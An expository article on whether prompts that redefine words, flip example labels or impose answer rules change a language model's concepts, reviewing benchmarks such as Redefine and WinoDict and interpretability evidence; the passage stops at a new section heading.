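# Redefining words in a prompt, and whether language model concepts depend on context

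## Background: four ways a prompt can change how a word is applied

People direct a large language model by writing a prompt, a text that the model continues. A prompt can change how the model applies a familiar word. If a user writes that "planet" will now also cover large moons, and then asks whether Jupiter's moon Ganymede is a planet, the model may answer yes when it would otherwise have answered no. The question is then whether the model's concept of a planet has changed or only its use of the word. Researchers have studied this by recording what models answer when a prompt conflicts with what the models learned in training, and by examining the numbers inside the models while they answer.

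*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses one common requirement for having a concept, that it can be applied correctly or incorrectly by a standard independent of what seems right to whoever is applying it. Its example is Anthropic's model Claude, which described its physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers artificially strengthened its internal signal for the bridge. This is a mistake because Claude does not meet the conditions for being the Golden Gate Bridge. Such conditions are a concept's *criteria of application*. Redefining a word can change whether a statement is a mistake. "Ganymede is a planet" is wrong by the *ordinary meaning* of "planet", the one a model uses when nothing in the prompt changes it, but may be correct by a *stipulated meaning*, one that a prompt assigns for the length of a task or text. When the prompt's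 meaning, premise or labelling determines the answer instead of the one from training, the prompt has produced an *override*.

### What happens inside a model when it reads a prompt

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds something to it; this running vector is called the *residual stream*. Attention, a component of each layer, lets a position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, so a definition can change the vectors at the word "planet" only if it comes before that word in the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector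 into a probability for each possible next token.

None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A change in behaviour that comes from the prompt rather than from new weights is called *in-context learning*. Many researchers study it only with worked examples. For instance, a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", and the model then translates "goodbye" into French. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that this is a narrow case. They also include any other use of earlier text that improves predictions about later text, such as following an instruction, playing a role or working out what a pronoun refers to. The broader sense is useful here because a prompt can give a word a new meaning through an instruction, a set of examples or a premise.

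The prompt competes with the model's *semantic prior*, the preference for a label or meaning that it learned in training. For Ganymede, this prior favours "no". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used the term in experiments with *flipped labels*, where the experimenters systematically swapped the category labels of the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) used it to explain why small models failed to learn such swaps.

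Researchers often look for a prompt's effect inside a model using a *probe*, a simple, usually linear classifier trained to read some property from the model's internal vectors, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. For instance, one could train a probe to tell planets from other bodies, then check whether it classifies Ganymede differently after a prompt redefines "planet". A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

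*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a particular internal vector. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the output is still "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

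A shift in a word's vector is weak evidence that the concept has changed, because ordinary changes of context also shift vectors. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared the vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence with their vectors in sentences about, for example, the sensory properties of the thing or the feelings it evokes. None of the sentences redefined a word, but the vectors still moved, by different distances and in different directions. No single direction accounted for more than about 15 percent of the variation, and abstract words varied more than concrete ones. So if a definition shifts the vector for "planet", a researcher still has to show that the shift differs from what an ordinary change of context would produce.

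### Four operations on the word "planet"

Under the official scientific definition, which the International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2006) adopted by vote, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight bodies qualify. Pluto fails the last condition and is a "dwarf planet", which the definition treats as a separate class. The definition also excludes moons.

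The first way is a *word swap*, in which a prompt gives one word the meaning of another. If a prompt declares that "planet" means river, the word now applies to the Danube instead of Mars, but the facts of astronomy stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls this kind of definition stipulative, meaning that it defines a term without any commitment to how people used the term before. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tests many such swaps on a model. For example, a model told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" should use "letter" to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. That completion still draws on what the model learned about cats and their prey, but uses a different word for the answer. Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the substituted word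 in sentences of this kind rose from 0 to 59 percent.

A *change of criteria* keeps the word within astronomy but changes which bodies it covers. For example, a prompt might define "planet" as any round body orbiting in the solar system, other than the Sun, that is at least as large across as Mercury. By NASA's figures, Mercury is 4,879 km across, so Jupiter's moon Ganymede (5,262 km) and Saturn's moon Titan (5,150 km) qualify, while Jupiter's moon Callisto (4,821 km) and Pluto (2,374 km) do not. With the familiar eight, that makes ten planets. If the definition instead said "larger across than Mercury", it would exclude Mercury itself and leave nine.

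This second definition keeps most of the old use and stipulates the rest, so it is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an explication. It is also close to a position some scientists hold. *Moons Are Planets* (2021), a study of how astronomers and planetary scientists have used the concept, argues that large moons are planets and that the IAU mistook a folk classification for a scientific one.

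A *supposition* changes a fact but keeps the criteria for applying the word. For example, a prompt might suppose that Pluto is as large as Earth. Whether Pluto would then be a planet depends on whether it could clear its orbit. *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (Margot, 2015) tests this by dividing a body's mass by the minimum mass needed to clear its orbit within the star's lifetime. A body that scores above 1 is a planet. The real Pluto has 0.0022 of Earth's mass and scores 0.028. The score is proportional to mass, so a Pluto with Earth's mass would score about 13. A Pluto with Earth's width but its own lower density would have about a third of Earth's mass and score about 4. In either case, Pluto would be a planet by the same criteria that exclude it now.

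Alan Stern, who leads the New Horizons mission to Pluto, would dispute that answer. He told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that even Earth could not clear Pluto's zone, because a body farther from the Sun needs more mass to do so. An experimenter who marks "yes" as correct is relying on Margot's test, and a model that answers "no" may have applied the supposition but followed Stern's reasoning instead.

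The last operation is an *answer rule*, under which the model must say "no" when the true answer is "yes", and "yes" when it is "no". The rule changes neither the meaning of "planet" nor any fact about the solar system. If a model follows the rule by reasoning, it works out the ordinary answer and then reverses it.

### Which questions tell the operations apart

We can seldom tell from a single answer which of these a model has done. The table gives the correct answers to four questions, using Margot's test for the supposition.

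| Question | No special prompt | Word swap | Changed criteria | Supposition | Answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mars a planet? | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Is Ganymede a planet? | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Is Pluto a planet? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Is the Danube a planet? | no | yes | no | no | yes |

In every row, two of the four operations give "yes" and two give "no". A model that says Ganymede is a planet may have adopted the new criteria, or it may just be following the answer rule and reversing its answers. Asking about Mars would show which, since the new criteria give "yes" and the answer rule gives "no". Mars also separates the answer rule from the supposition, which both give "yes" for Pluto. Together, the questions about Mars, Ganymede and Pluto give a different set of answers for each operation, and another for a model that has ignored the prompt. Callisto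 is a useful further check because the new criteria exclude it, but a model that has only picked up the loose idea that big moons now count will call it a planet.

Asking more questions of the same form does not always distinguish a redefinition from an answer rule. Suppose a prompt redefines "planet" as "anything that is not a planet in the ordinary sense". The correct answer to every question of the form "Is this a planet?" would then be the same as under an answer rule that swaps yes and no, even though the redefinition changes the word's meaning and the answer rule changes only what the model says at the end.

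Asking a question that does not contain the word avoids this problem. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends doing the same in arguments between people, by barring the disputed term and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Two people who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to disagree about once "planet" is barred, which would mean they differed only over the word. Chalmers allows that the test can fail for very basic terms, because barring them may leave no words for stating the rest of the dispute.

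The same test works on one model with and without a special prompt. For example, the true answer to "Is Pluto wider than Mercury?" is "no". It stays "no" under the word swap and the changed criteria, which affect only sentences that contain "planet". It becomes "yes" under the supposition, and also under an answer rule that covers all yes-or-no questions. Asking for Pluto's diameter in kilometres distinguishes these two, because the answer becomes Earth's 12,756 under the supposition but remains 2,374 under the answer rule, which doesn't apply to numbers.

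Questions of this kind can show that a model has adopted new criteria for "planet", but not what happened to the old ones. A model that correctly classifies Titan as a planet and Callisto as not a planet may have revised its concept of a planet, or it may have formed a second concept alongside the first and applied the word "planet" to it. Hu and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists face a similar puzzle about how people's concepts can be both stable and flexible.

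### What the evidence has to decide

A prompt may change which concept a word refers to without changing the criteria for the original concept. On this view, the model learned a concept of a planet in training, and a new definition temporarily links the word "planet" to another concept instead, perhaps one the model has put together from familiar parts such as roundness and width.

Alternatively, the model may have learned one rule that takes context as an input, much as English speakers use different standards of "tall" for academics and basketball players. Its verdict on an object *x* would be *f*(*x*, *c*), where *c* is the context, instead of *f*(*x*). The rule *f* would be the same in every prompt, but the concept would be *context-relative*, meaning that the criteria for applying it differ between contexts.

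Alternatively, the model may build new criteria in each context from the prompt and anything relevant it learned in training. There would then be no stored standard for a new definition to replace. The ordinary meaning of "planet" would be the criteria the model builds when the prompt contains nothing special about the word.

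## Overriding a category by example: flipped labels

A prompt can give a word a new use without defining it, by showing examples with flipped labels. A prompt might, for instance, label every favourable film review "negative" and every hostile one "positive", then end with a new favourable review and a blank for its label. A model that follows the examples will write "negative", while one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the labels will write "positive".

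### How to tell an override from a lost prior

The experimenter starts with correctly labelled examples, then swaps the labels on a growing share of them until every label is wrong. After reading the examples, the model labels new reviews. The experimenter always scores its answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples loses accuracy.

The size of the drop in accuracy shows whether a model has adopted the flipped labels. If there are two labels and half the test reviews belong to each, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that drops from 90% to 50% when all the examples carry flipped labels has stopped using the labels in the ordinary way but hasn't adopted the new way. It might be guessing, or writing "positive" every time. Accuracy well below 50% shows an override, because a model can be wrong that often only if it still tells the two kinds of review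 apart and attaches the labels the other way round.

Even a perfect override would rarely bring accuracy down to zero. A model that scores 80% with ordinary labels misjudges a fifth of the reviews. If it flipped every answer, only its answers for those reviews would match the ordinary labels, and it would score 20%.

### The first results, on older models

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* ran this test in 2023 on since-replaced models from OpenAI and Google. It used six two-label tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and recognising duplicate questions. The experimenters did not flip the labels in a seventh task, sorting questions by type, because it had six labels. Each prompt had 32 examples, 16 per label.

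OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy when the examples in the prompt had correct labels and 22.5% when every label was flipped. That is most of the way to the 9.7% that a complete flip in its answers would have given. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers, and the paper concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. PaLM provides the best support for this because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters (weights), fell only to the level of guessing, and the paper counted it as "small" because it behaved like the small models.

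Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained to follow instructions, did not go below chance with flipped labels at any size. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, so that the model had to learn the mapping from the examples but had no ordinary meaning to overcome. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM here, by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest version. Together, the results suggest that instruction tuning improved the model's ability to learn a mapping from examples, but strengthened its reliance on the labels' ordinary meaning even more.

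Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to undo this with more training. They trained Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that only the examples revealed the task. They then tested the models on flipped labels, which had not appeared in the training. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the flipped label, the reverse of the earlier study's scoring. Average scores rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest, but were still close to chance. On some datasets, the models clearly followed the flipped labels. After the training, the smallest model scored 6.3 points lower on tasks with ordinary labels and instructions.

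These results seem to conflict with a well-known earlier one. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones barely hurt performance across 12 models, including GPT-3. They argued that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer. That account doesn't explain why flipped labels can reverse a model's answers. The difference is probably that flipped labels offer a consistent alternative to the ordinary mapping. With random labels there is no such alternative, so the model can fall back on its prior.

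How much changing the labels lowers accuracy also depends on the model and the number of examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 40 examples to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and consistently wrong labels lowered it by 28.

*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) provides some evidence that a model handles the type of answer and the particular answer separately. It copied activations between prompts in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. This transferred the type of answer, such as a food instead of a sport, in every trial, but transferred a specific pairing, such as Tim with basketball, in only 62% of trials, and less often when the model's prior for an answer was strong. Random labels would destroy the information about specific pairings while leaving the type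 of answer intact.

### Weighing the prior against the examples

One way to explain why some models follow flipped labels and others don't is to treat the examples as evidence. The model starts with a high probability that "positive" means favourable, and each flipped example lowers it a little.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a model starts with odds of 19 to 1 (a probability of 95%) in favour of the usual mapping, and that each flipped example divides those odds by 1.2. After *n* flipped examples, the odds are 19 / 1.2ⁿ.

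| Flipped examples | Odds | Probability of the flipped mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 for the usual mapping | 5% |
| 8 | 4.4 to 1 for the usual mapping | 18% |
| 16 | 1.03 to 1 for the usual mapping | 49% |
| 17 | 1.17 to 1 for the flipped mapping | 54% |
| 32 | 18 to 1 for the flipped mapping | 95% |

The flipped mapping becomes more likely than the original at the seventeenth example. An experimenter who stopped at eight would conclude that this model couldn't flip its labels, even though it would flip them almost completely with 32. The calculation also fits the result on random labels. If half the examples support each mapping, their effects cancel and the odds stay at 19 to 1.

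*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) includes instructions in the same calculation as examples. It writes the odds between two possible tasks as one ratio for the examples multiplied by another for the prior, the instruction and the question. If an instruction to classify sentiment multiplied the starting odds of the usual mapping by four, to 76 to 1, the model would need 24 flipped examples instead of 17.

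The weakest assumption is that every example counts equally. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) found that evidence built up at a steady rate in an artificial task, where the researchers could calculate exactly how much each example should count, but real prompts may behave differently. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a similar model in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. On flipped labels for financial news, this model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the language model's behaviour on held-out data. The language model needed many more examples to flip these labels than to adopt a persona.

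The starting odds may not be enough to predict when a model flips, either. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a prior by both which way it leans and how much past evidence it represents. In their example, two priors favour the old label by 30 to 1. If the prior represents very little evidence, one contrary example raises the new label's probability to 77%. If it represents ten times as much, three contrary examples raise it only to 51%. They suggest that large models flip sooner because their priors about any two labels represent very little evidence. This could explain the 2023 results, but the numbers in the example are invented, not measured from a model.

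### Can small models flip their labels?

Two studies from late 2025 report seemingly opposite results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that none could override the meaning of its labels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and reported that all could learn flipped labels. The seven included state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens, and hybrids of the two designs.

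| | *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most examples in a prompt | 8 | 32 |
| Headline measure | share of answers matching both the true and the flipped label | gain in matching the flipped label, compared with no examples |
| Ordinary performance with no examples | often high, such as 90.5% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews | low, with scores of 27.7 to 34.6 out of 100 |

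The first study's claim is based on a "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero in every condition. The rate could only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and these are always different. Even a model that flipped perfectly would score zero.

The accuracy figures in the same paper are more informative. On film reviews, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (not instruction-tuned) scored 91.9% after eight correctly labelled examples and 37.4% after eight flipped ones, which is well below chance and about two-thirds of the way to a complete flip. No other model scored as low with flipped labels. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4%, and the other six models stayed above 50%, with Gemma-3-4B at 81.6%. But eight is a small number of examples, and the prompt told the models to classify the sentiment of the review, which favours the ordinary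 mapping. Accuracy on this task was still falling between the fourth and eighth example for every model, so some of the others might have flipped with more examples.

Wang and colleagues' result is weaker than it sounds for a different reason. They flipped the labels in both the examples and the test set, and scored the models with macro-F1, which weights every label equally regardless of how common it is. With 32 examples, the models scored 41.3 to 46.5 on flipped labels, up from 34.4 to 38.5 with none. That is a real gain, but the models had very little prior to overcome, since with no examples they were no better at giving the true labels than the flipped ones. The experiment shows that small models can learn an unusual mapping on tasks they could barely do before. The Llama result is better evidence on whether they can give up a mapping they already apply well.

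Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured both sides of the contest in one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3. They wrote each 12-example prompt twice, with the same sentences but the two label words exchanged. One task, for instance, was to label sentences about animals or food with the words "animal" and "food". For each version they measured the margin, which is how strongly the model prefers the label that the examples support. With ordinary labels, the examples and the words' meanings pull the same way. With flipped labels, they pull in opposite directions. Adding and subtracting the two margins gives the strength of each pull:

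- margin with ordinary labels = pull of the examples + pull of the meaning
- margin with flipped labels = pull of the examples − pull of the meaning

The pull of the examples and the pull of the model's prior both grew with model size, but the pull of the examples grew faster. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the examples' pull was 1.07 nats (units of the natural logarithm of the odds) and the prior's was 1.10. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they were 3.90 and 2.85. The margin in favour of the flipped label therefore rose from −0.03 to 1.05 nats, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. So even a fairly small model can follow flipped labels, despite having a stronger prior than a smaller model that can't.

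The instruction-tuned model in this study behaved somewhat differently from Flan-PaLM. In the 4-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning multiplied both pulls by about 2.5, to 7.30 for the examples and 6.75 for the meaning, so the flipped labels had a slightly stronger pull on average.

These are still small models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested some newer ones on a related problem, where an image conflicts with what a model expects from training. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on its "complex" questions in every model family, from 9.7% for Qwen3-VL to 30.3% for Qwen3.5. But these examples help the model towards the true answer, which the image also supports, while flipped labels have to lead it away from a true answer.

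### Reading the model's answer before it is finished

Halawi and colleagues studied how a model's answer develops from layer to layer when the examples in its prompt have wrong labels. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. This gives a provisional answer at each layer without training a probe.

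In the early layers, the provisional answers were about equally accurate whether the examples had correct or wrong labels. Wrong labels began to make the answers less accurate at a particular depth, which was similar across datasets for any one model. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. Over 14 datasets, the full model's accuracy after examples with wrong labels averaged 37.4%, but it rose to 47.7% when the researchers removed the contribution of every layer after the sixteenth. With correct labels, removing those layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

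Halawi and colleagues traced much of this to attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Some heads, called *induction heads*, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. The heads that mattered here, which the researchers called *false induction heads*, did something similar with items from the same category. In one prompt, the examples labelled vegetables as "sport". When the model reached "beet", one head attended to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

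To test whether these heads caused the errors, the researchers picked the five in GPT-J that showed the pattern most strongly on a toy dataset and set their output to zero. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels on the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect. That is a large effect for about 1% of the model's heads, though most of the gap remained.

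*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found the same pattern with a more extreme prompt, in which all eight examples had the same label. If that label was "cat", models with up to 8 billion parameters almost never answered "dog" to a description of a dog. Yet in Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave the right answer nearly every time at layers 9 to 11, before accuracy fell to zero by layer 14. In another small model, Pythia-1B, activation patching restored the information needed for the right answer. Copying attention outputs at three layers from a run with correct labels raised the probability of "dog" from 5% to 43%, nearly its level in that run.

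Liu argues that this behaviour is too abrupt for the gradual weighing of evidence described above. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", and never when all eight were. But a jump at that point isn't surprising, because a single "dog" rules out the hypothesis that the answer is always "cat", and without it nothing in the prompt contradicts that hypothesis. Liu's test with five different nonsense labels is harder to explain as weighing evidence. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", although the labels had no useful pattern. This fits Min and colleagues' view that models use examples to identify which answers are available.

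### A changed category or an inverted answer?

A model that calls a favourable review "negative" may have swapped the two label words, or may be following a rule to give the opposite answer, as on an "opposite day". With only two labels, we cannot use accuracy to distinguish these explanations.

Tasks with more than two labels help a little in telling whether a model learns the new labels or just reverses the old ones, because no label then has a single opposite. Halawi and colleagues shifted each label to the next category in a cycle. As the number of examples grew to 40, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the specific wrong label that the examples supported. Simple reversal cannot explain this, so GPT-J was learning which label went with which category.

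They also tested whether the model treats "positive" and "negative" as arbitrary symbols when the labels are flipped. They replaced the two words with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews and repeated the logit lens measurement with wrong labels. The intermediate layers gave the ordinary answer more often than chance with "positive" and "negative", but not with "A" and "B". So the label words keep some of their ordinary meaning inside the model even when the final answer goes against it.

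Gao and Gao's experiments suggest how the two can coexist. The model stores each example sentence's category at the position of the label that follows. Heads in later layers then find the labels stored with the new sentence's category and copy them. With arbitrary labels, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the model's preference, while replacing one example's sentence with another from the same category barely changed it. With meaningful labels, the same kinds of head carry the examples' influence, while the labels' ordinary meaning reaches the answer by another route. Other heads suppress that meaning, more strongly in larger models.

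On this account, a model given flipped labels sorts the sentences as it did before but looks up a different label for each group, while the old label still competes with the new one. The categories stay the same, and the model doesn't reach its usual answer and then reverse it. This is closest to a word swap, and it fits the view that a prompt links a word to another concept without changing the criteria for either concept.

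Flipped labels can hardly show whether a model has adopted new criteria, though, because they leave the boundary between the categories unchanged. All the favourable reviews still share one label. To test for new criteria, a prompt would have to move the boundary, for example by labelling enthusiastic reviews "positive" and both mildly favourable and hostile ones "negative". A model could not follow those examples by swapping the two labels or reversing its usual answers.

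## Overriding a meaning by definition: whether models follow it

A prompt can also state a new meaning for a word. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), for example, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues told models that a minute has 100 seconds, then asked how many seconds a runner would need to cover 42 km at 170 metres per minute. With that definition, the answer is about 24,700 instead of the usual 14,800.

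To get this right, a model first has to register the definition, which includes treating it as a rule for the task rather than a mistake to correct. It then has to apply the definition when "minute" appears again in the runner's speed. Finally, it has to draw the consequence by multiplying 247 minutes by 100. A model that fails at any of these steps may well answer 14,800, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

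A definition may also leave some consequences unspecified. If the question had required an answer in hours, that answer would have depended on whether an hour still has 60 minutes or still has 3,600 seconds.

### The Redefine task

In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 items. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks the model to choose whether its first digit is 4 or 3. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

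In every model family that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, the score expected from guessing, while more than half of the largest scored at or below it. The researchers propose that larger models rely less on the information in the prompt because they have a stronger semantic prior.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same items on four sizes of Google's PaLM. In some runs, they added one solved example to the prompt, with or without the reasoning written out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

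| PaLM parameters | Redefinition only | One solved example | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 71.5 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion | 64.7 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| 62 billion | 56.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| 540 billion | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

Their tentative explanation is that answering by the ordinary meaning is an easier "distractor" task. On this account, small models can't do either task and so guess, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and very large ones can do the real task. The explanation doesn't fit the first column well, because the smallest PaLM scored far above chance and the largest one's performance hadn't recovered.

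The smallest model may have answered correctly without using the definition. In the π item, the correct digit, 4, begins a number that the prompt has just given, while 3 appears only among the options. A model that favoured what it had just read would choose 4. Some of the decline with size could therefore come from larger models dropping this shortcut rather than losing any ability to use definitions.

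The result is also hard to reconcile with the flipped-label experiment, in which larger PaLM models were better at overriding their priors. But the prompt in that experiment contained 32 examples, while the prompt here contained one sentence. These PaLM models were trained only to continue text, and adding one solved example raised the largest model's score by 21 points. The example may have made it clear that the answer should follow the redefinition.

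*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) reports results for three much newer models on all 1,244 items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, and its GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinitions, both models gave the ordinary answer about 98% of the time, so the redefinitions were changing their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0% of the items, a lower score than the smallest PaLM's, so a recent model isn't necessarily good at this.

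### Using a redefined word to understand a sentence

Redefine mostly tests models on the redefined symbol directly, whereas *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) tests whether they can use a definition to work out what a sentence means. It adapts existing puzzles such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where the model has to decide who "they" are. The answer is the councilmen, but it would be the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". The researchers replaced the key word with an invented one, such as "plested", and supplied a dictionary definition. The result was 496 items from two sets of puzzles, Winograd and WinoGrande.

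One condition attached the new definitions to familiar words. For instance, a prompt might say that "to paint" means to be scared of something, and then use the clause "because they painted violence" in a sentence. The table shows how often the largest PaLM was right when the prompt included five solved examples and the definition, if there was one, came before the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

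| Key word in the sentence | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Original word, no definition | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Invented word with a definition | 72.2 | 62.7 |
| Familiar word with a new definition | 66.1 | 60.8 |

Most of the drop in performance came from having to rely on a definition. Replacing the original word with an invented one lowered scores by about 23 points on both sets, while using a familiar word with the wrong associations lowered them by only a further 6.1 and 1.9 points. So when a model fails to follow a redefinition, interference from the word's ordinary meaning may be only part of the problem.

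Synonyms worked better than definitions when the explanation came after the sentence. In that order, PaLM scored 83.3% on Winograd when a synonym gave a familiar word its new meaning, and 75.6% when a definition did. A synonym lets the model swap one known word for another, while a definition requires it to put the meaning together.

Larger models did better with invented words. On Winograd, PaLM's score rose from 59.1% with 8 billion parameters to 78.6% with 540 billion. But Eisenschlos and colleagues report the familiar-word condition only for the largest model, so their results don't show whether larger models are also better at overriding a word's existing meaning.

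### Redefined constants and units

Stringli and colleagues redefined words with firmly established meanings, using 15 mathematical and physical constants and a similar number of units. They tested 19 models from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon. In some prompts, π became 4.5, 500 or −10. In others, it took the value of another constant, such as the golden ratio or, in the hardest version, Planck's constant, which is almost zero.

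The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the model had to give the first digit, multiply π by 3, or give the Earth's surface area. The researchers called an answer "anchored" if it would have been correct without the redefinition but was wrong with it. The table shows the percentage of anchored answers from Meta's Llama 3 models for the hardest kind of swap.

| Llama 3 parameters | First digit | Simple calculation | Several steps | Several steps, multiple choice |
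|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 20 | 27 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 billion | 33 | 13 | 33 | 73 |
| 405 billion | 27 | 7 | 53 | 93 |

Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models anchor more, but these figures support that only for the hardest questions. On simple calculations, the largest model anchored least. Each percentage comes from 15 questions, so one answer changes it by nearly 7 percentage points.

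A model can give the old answer only if it can work it out. Without any redefinition, the smallest Llama answered 53% of the hardest questions correctly and the largest answered 73%. This gap accounts for some of the rise in anchoring but not all of it.

A more basic problem with the hardest questions is that 11 of the 15 never name the redefined constant. For example, "What is the Earth's surface area?" doesn't contain "π". If a prompt makes "π" a name for Planck's constant, the Earth stays the same size, and 4πr² is no longer the formula for its surface area. The ordinary answer, about 510 million square kilometres, is still correct. But the answer scored as correct comes from putting the new value into the old formula, which gives a surface area of almost zero.

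The study scores answers as if the redefinition meant supposing that the number π had a different value, rather than using the symbol in a new way. That reading is more natural for some of the physical constants, since one can imagine light travelling at a different speed. But a model that gives the Earth's usual area may have ignored the definition or applied it only to the symbol, and the study counts both as anchoring.

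The study also reports more "false confidence" in larger models, on the evidence that they refused less often. When the Llama models answered in their own words, without examples or prompted reasoning, refusals made up 56% of the smallest model's wrong answers, 39% of the middle one's and 1% of the largest one's. The pattern is less clear for Mistral's models, at 7% for the smallest and 16% for the largest. But the researchers didn't measure confidence itself, and a model that accepts an odd exercise and gets it wrong isn't necessarily confident in its answer.

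Asking for step-by-step reasoning did little to reduce anchoring on the hardest swaps, and the extended thinking mode of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made little difference. Solved examples worked best for about half of the models, which is consistent with PaLM's improvement on Redefine.

### Why size hurts in some tests and helps in others

Larger models tend to be better at using a definition, but they have also usually learned the ordinary answer better. Gao and Gao found something similar with flipped labels: both the examples and the labels' meaning had more influence on larger models. Whether a larger model does better therefore depends on which of the two affects its answers more in a given test.

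WinoDict's invented words have no ordinary meaning, so a larger model has less prior learning to override. Redefine uses symbols whose ordinary meaning every large model has learned, and it offers the ordinary answer as one of two options. Listing that answer can make a model much more likely to give it. On the hardest swaps, the largest Llama gave anchored answers to 53% of questions when it wrote its own answer and 93% when it chose from a list.

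Whether a model follows a new definition also depends on how strongly it has stored the old answer. Stringli and colleagues found less anchoring for units than for constants, and suggest this is because models have seen fewer calculations that use the units' exact values. Harder questions favor the old answer only in models capable of reaching it.

Newer models can also do much better. The largest PaLM scored 44.1% on Redefine in 2022, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.8% in 2026. We can't attribute the improvement to size alone, because the two models were also trained differently. But it does mean that the decline on Redefine as models got larger was specific to a particular generation of models and prompts, and that larger models aren't worse at following definitions in general.

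### Carrying a definition through a problem

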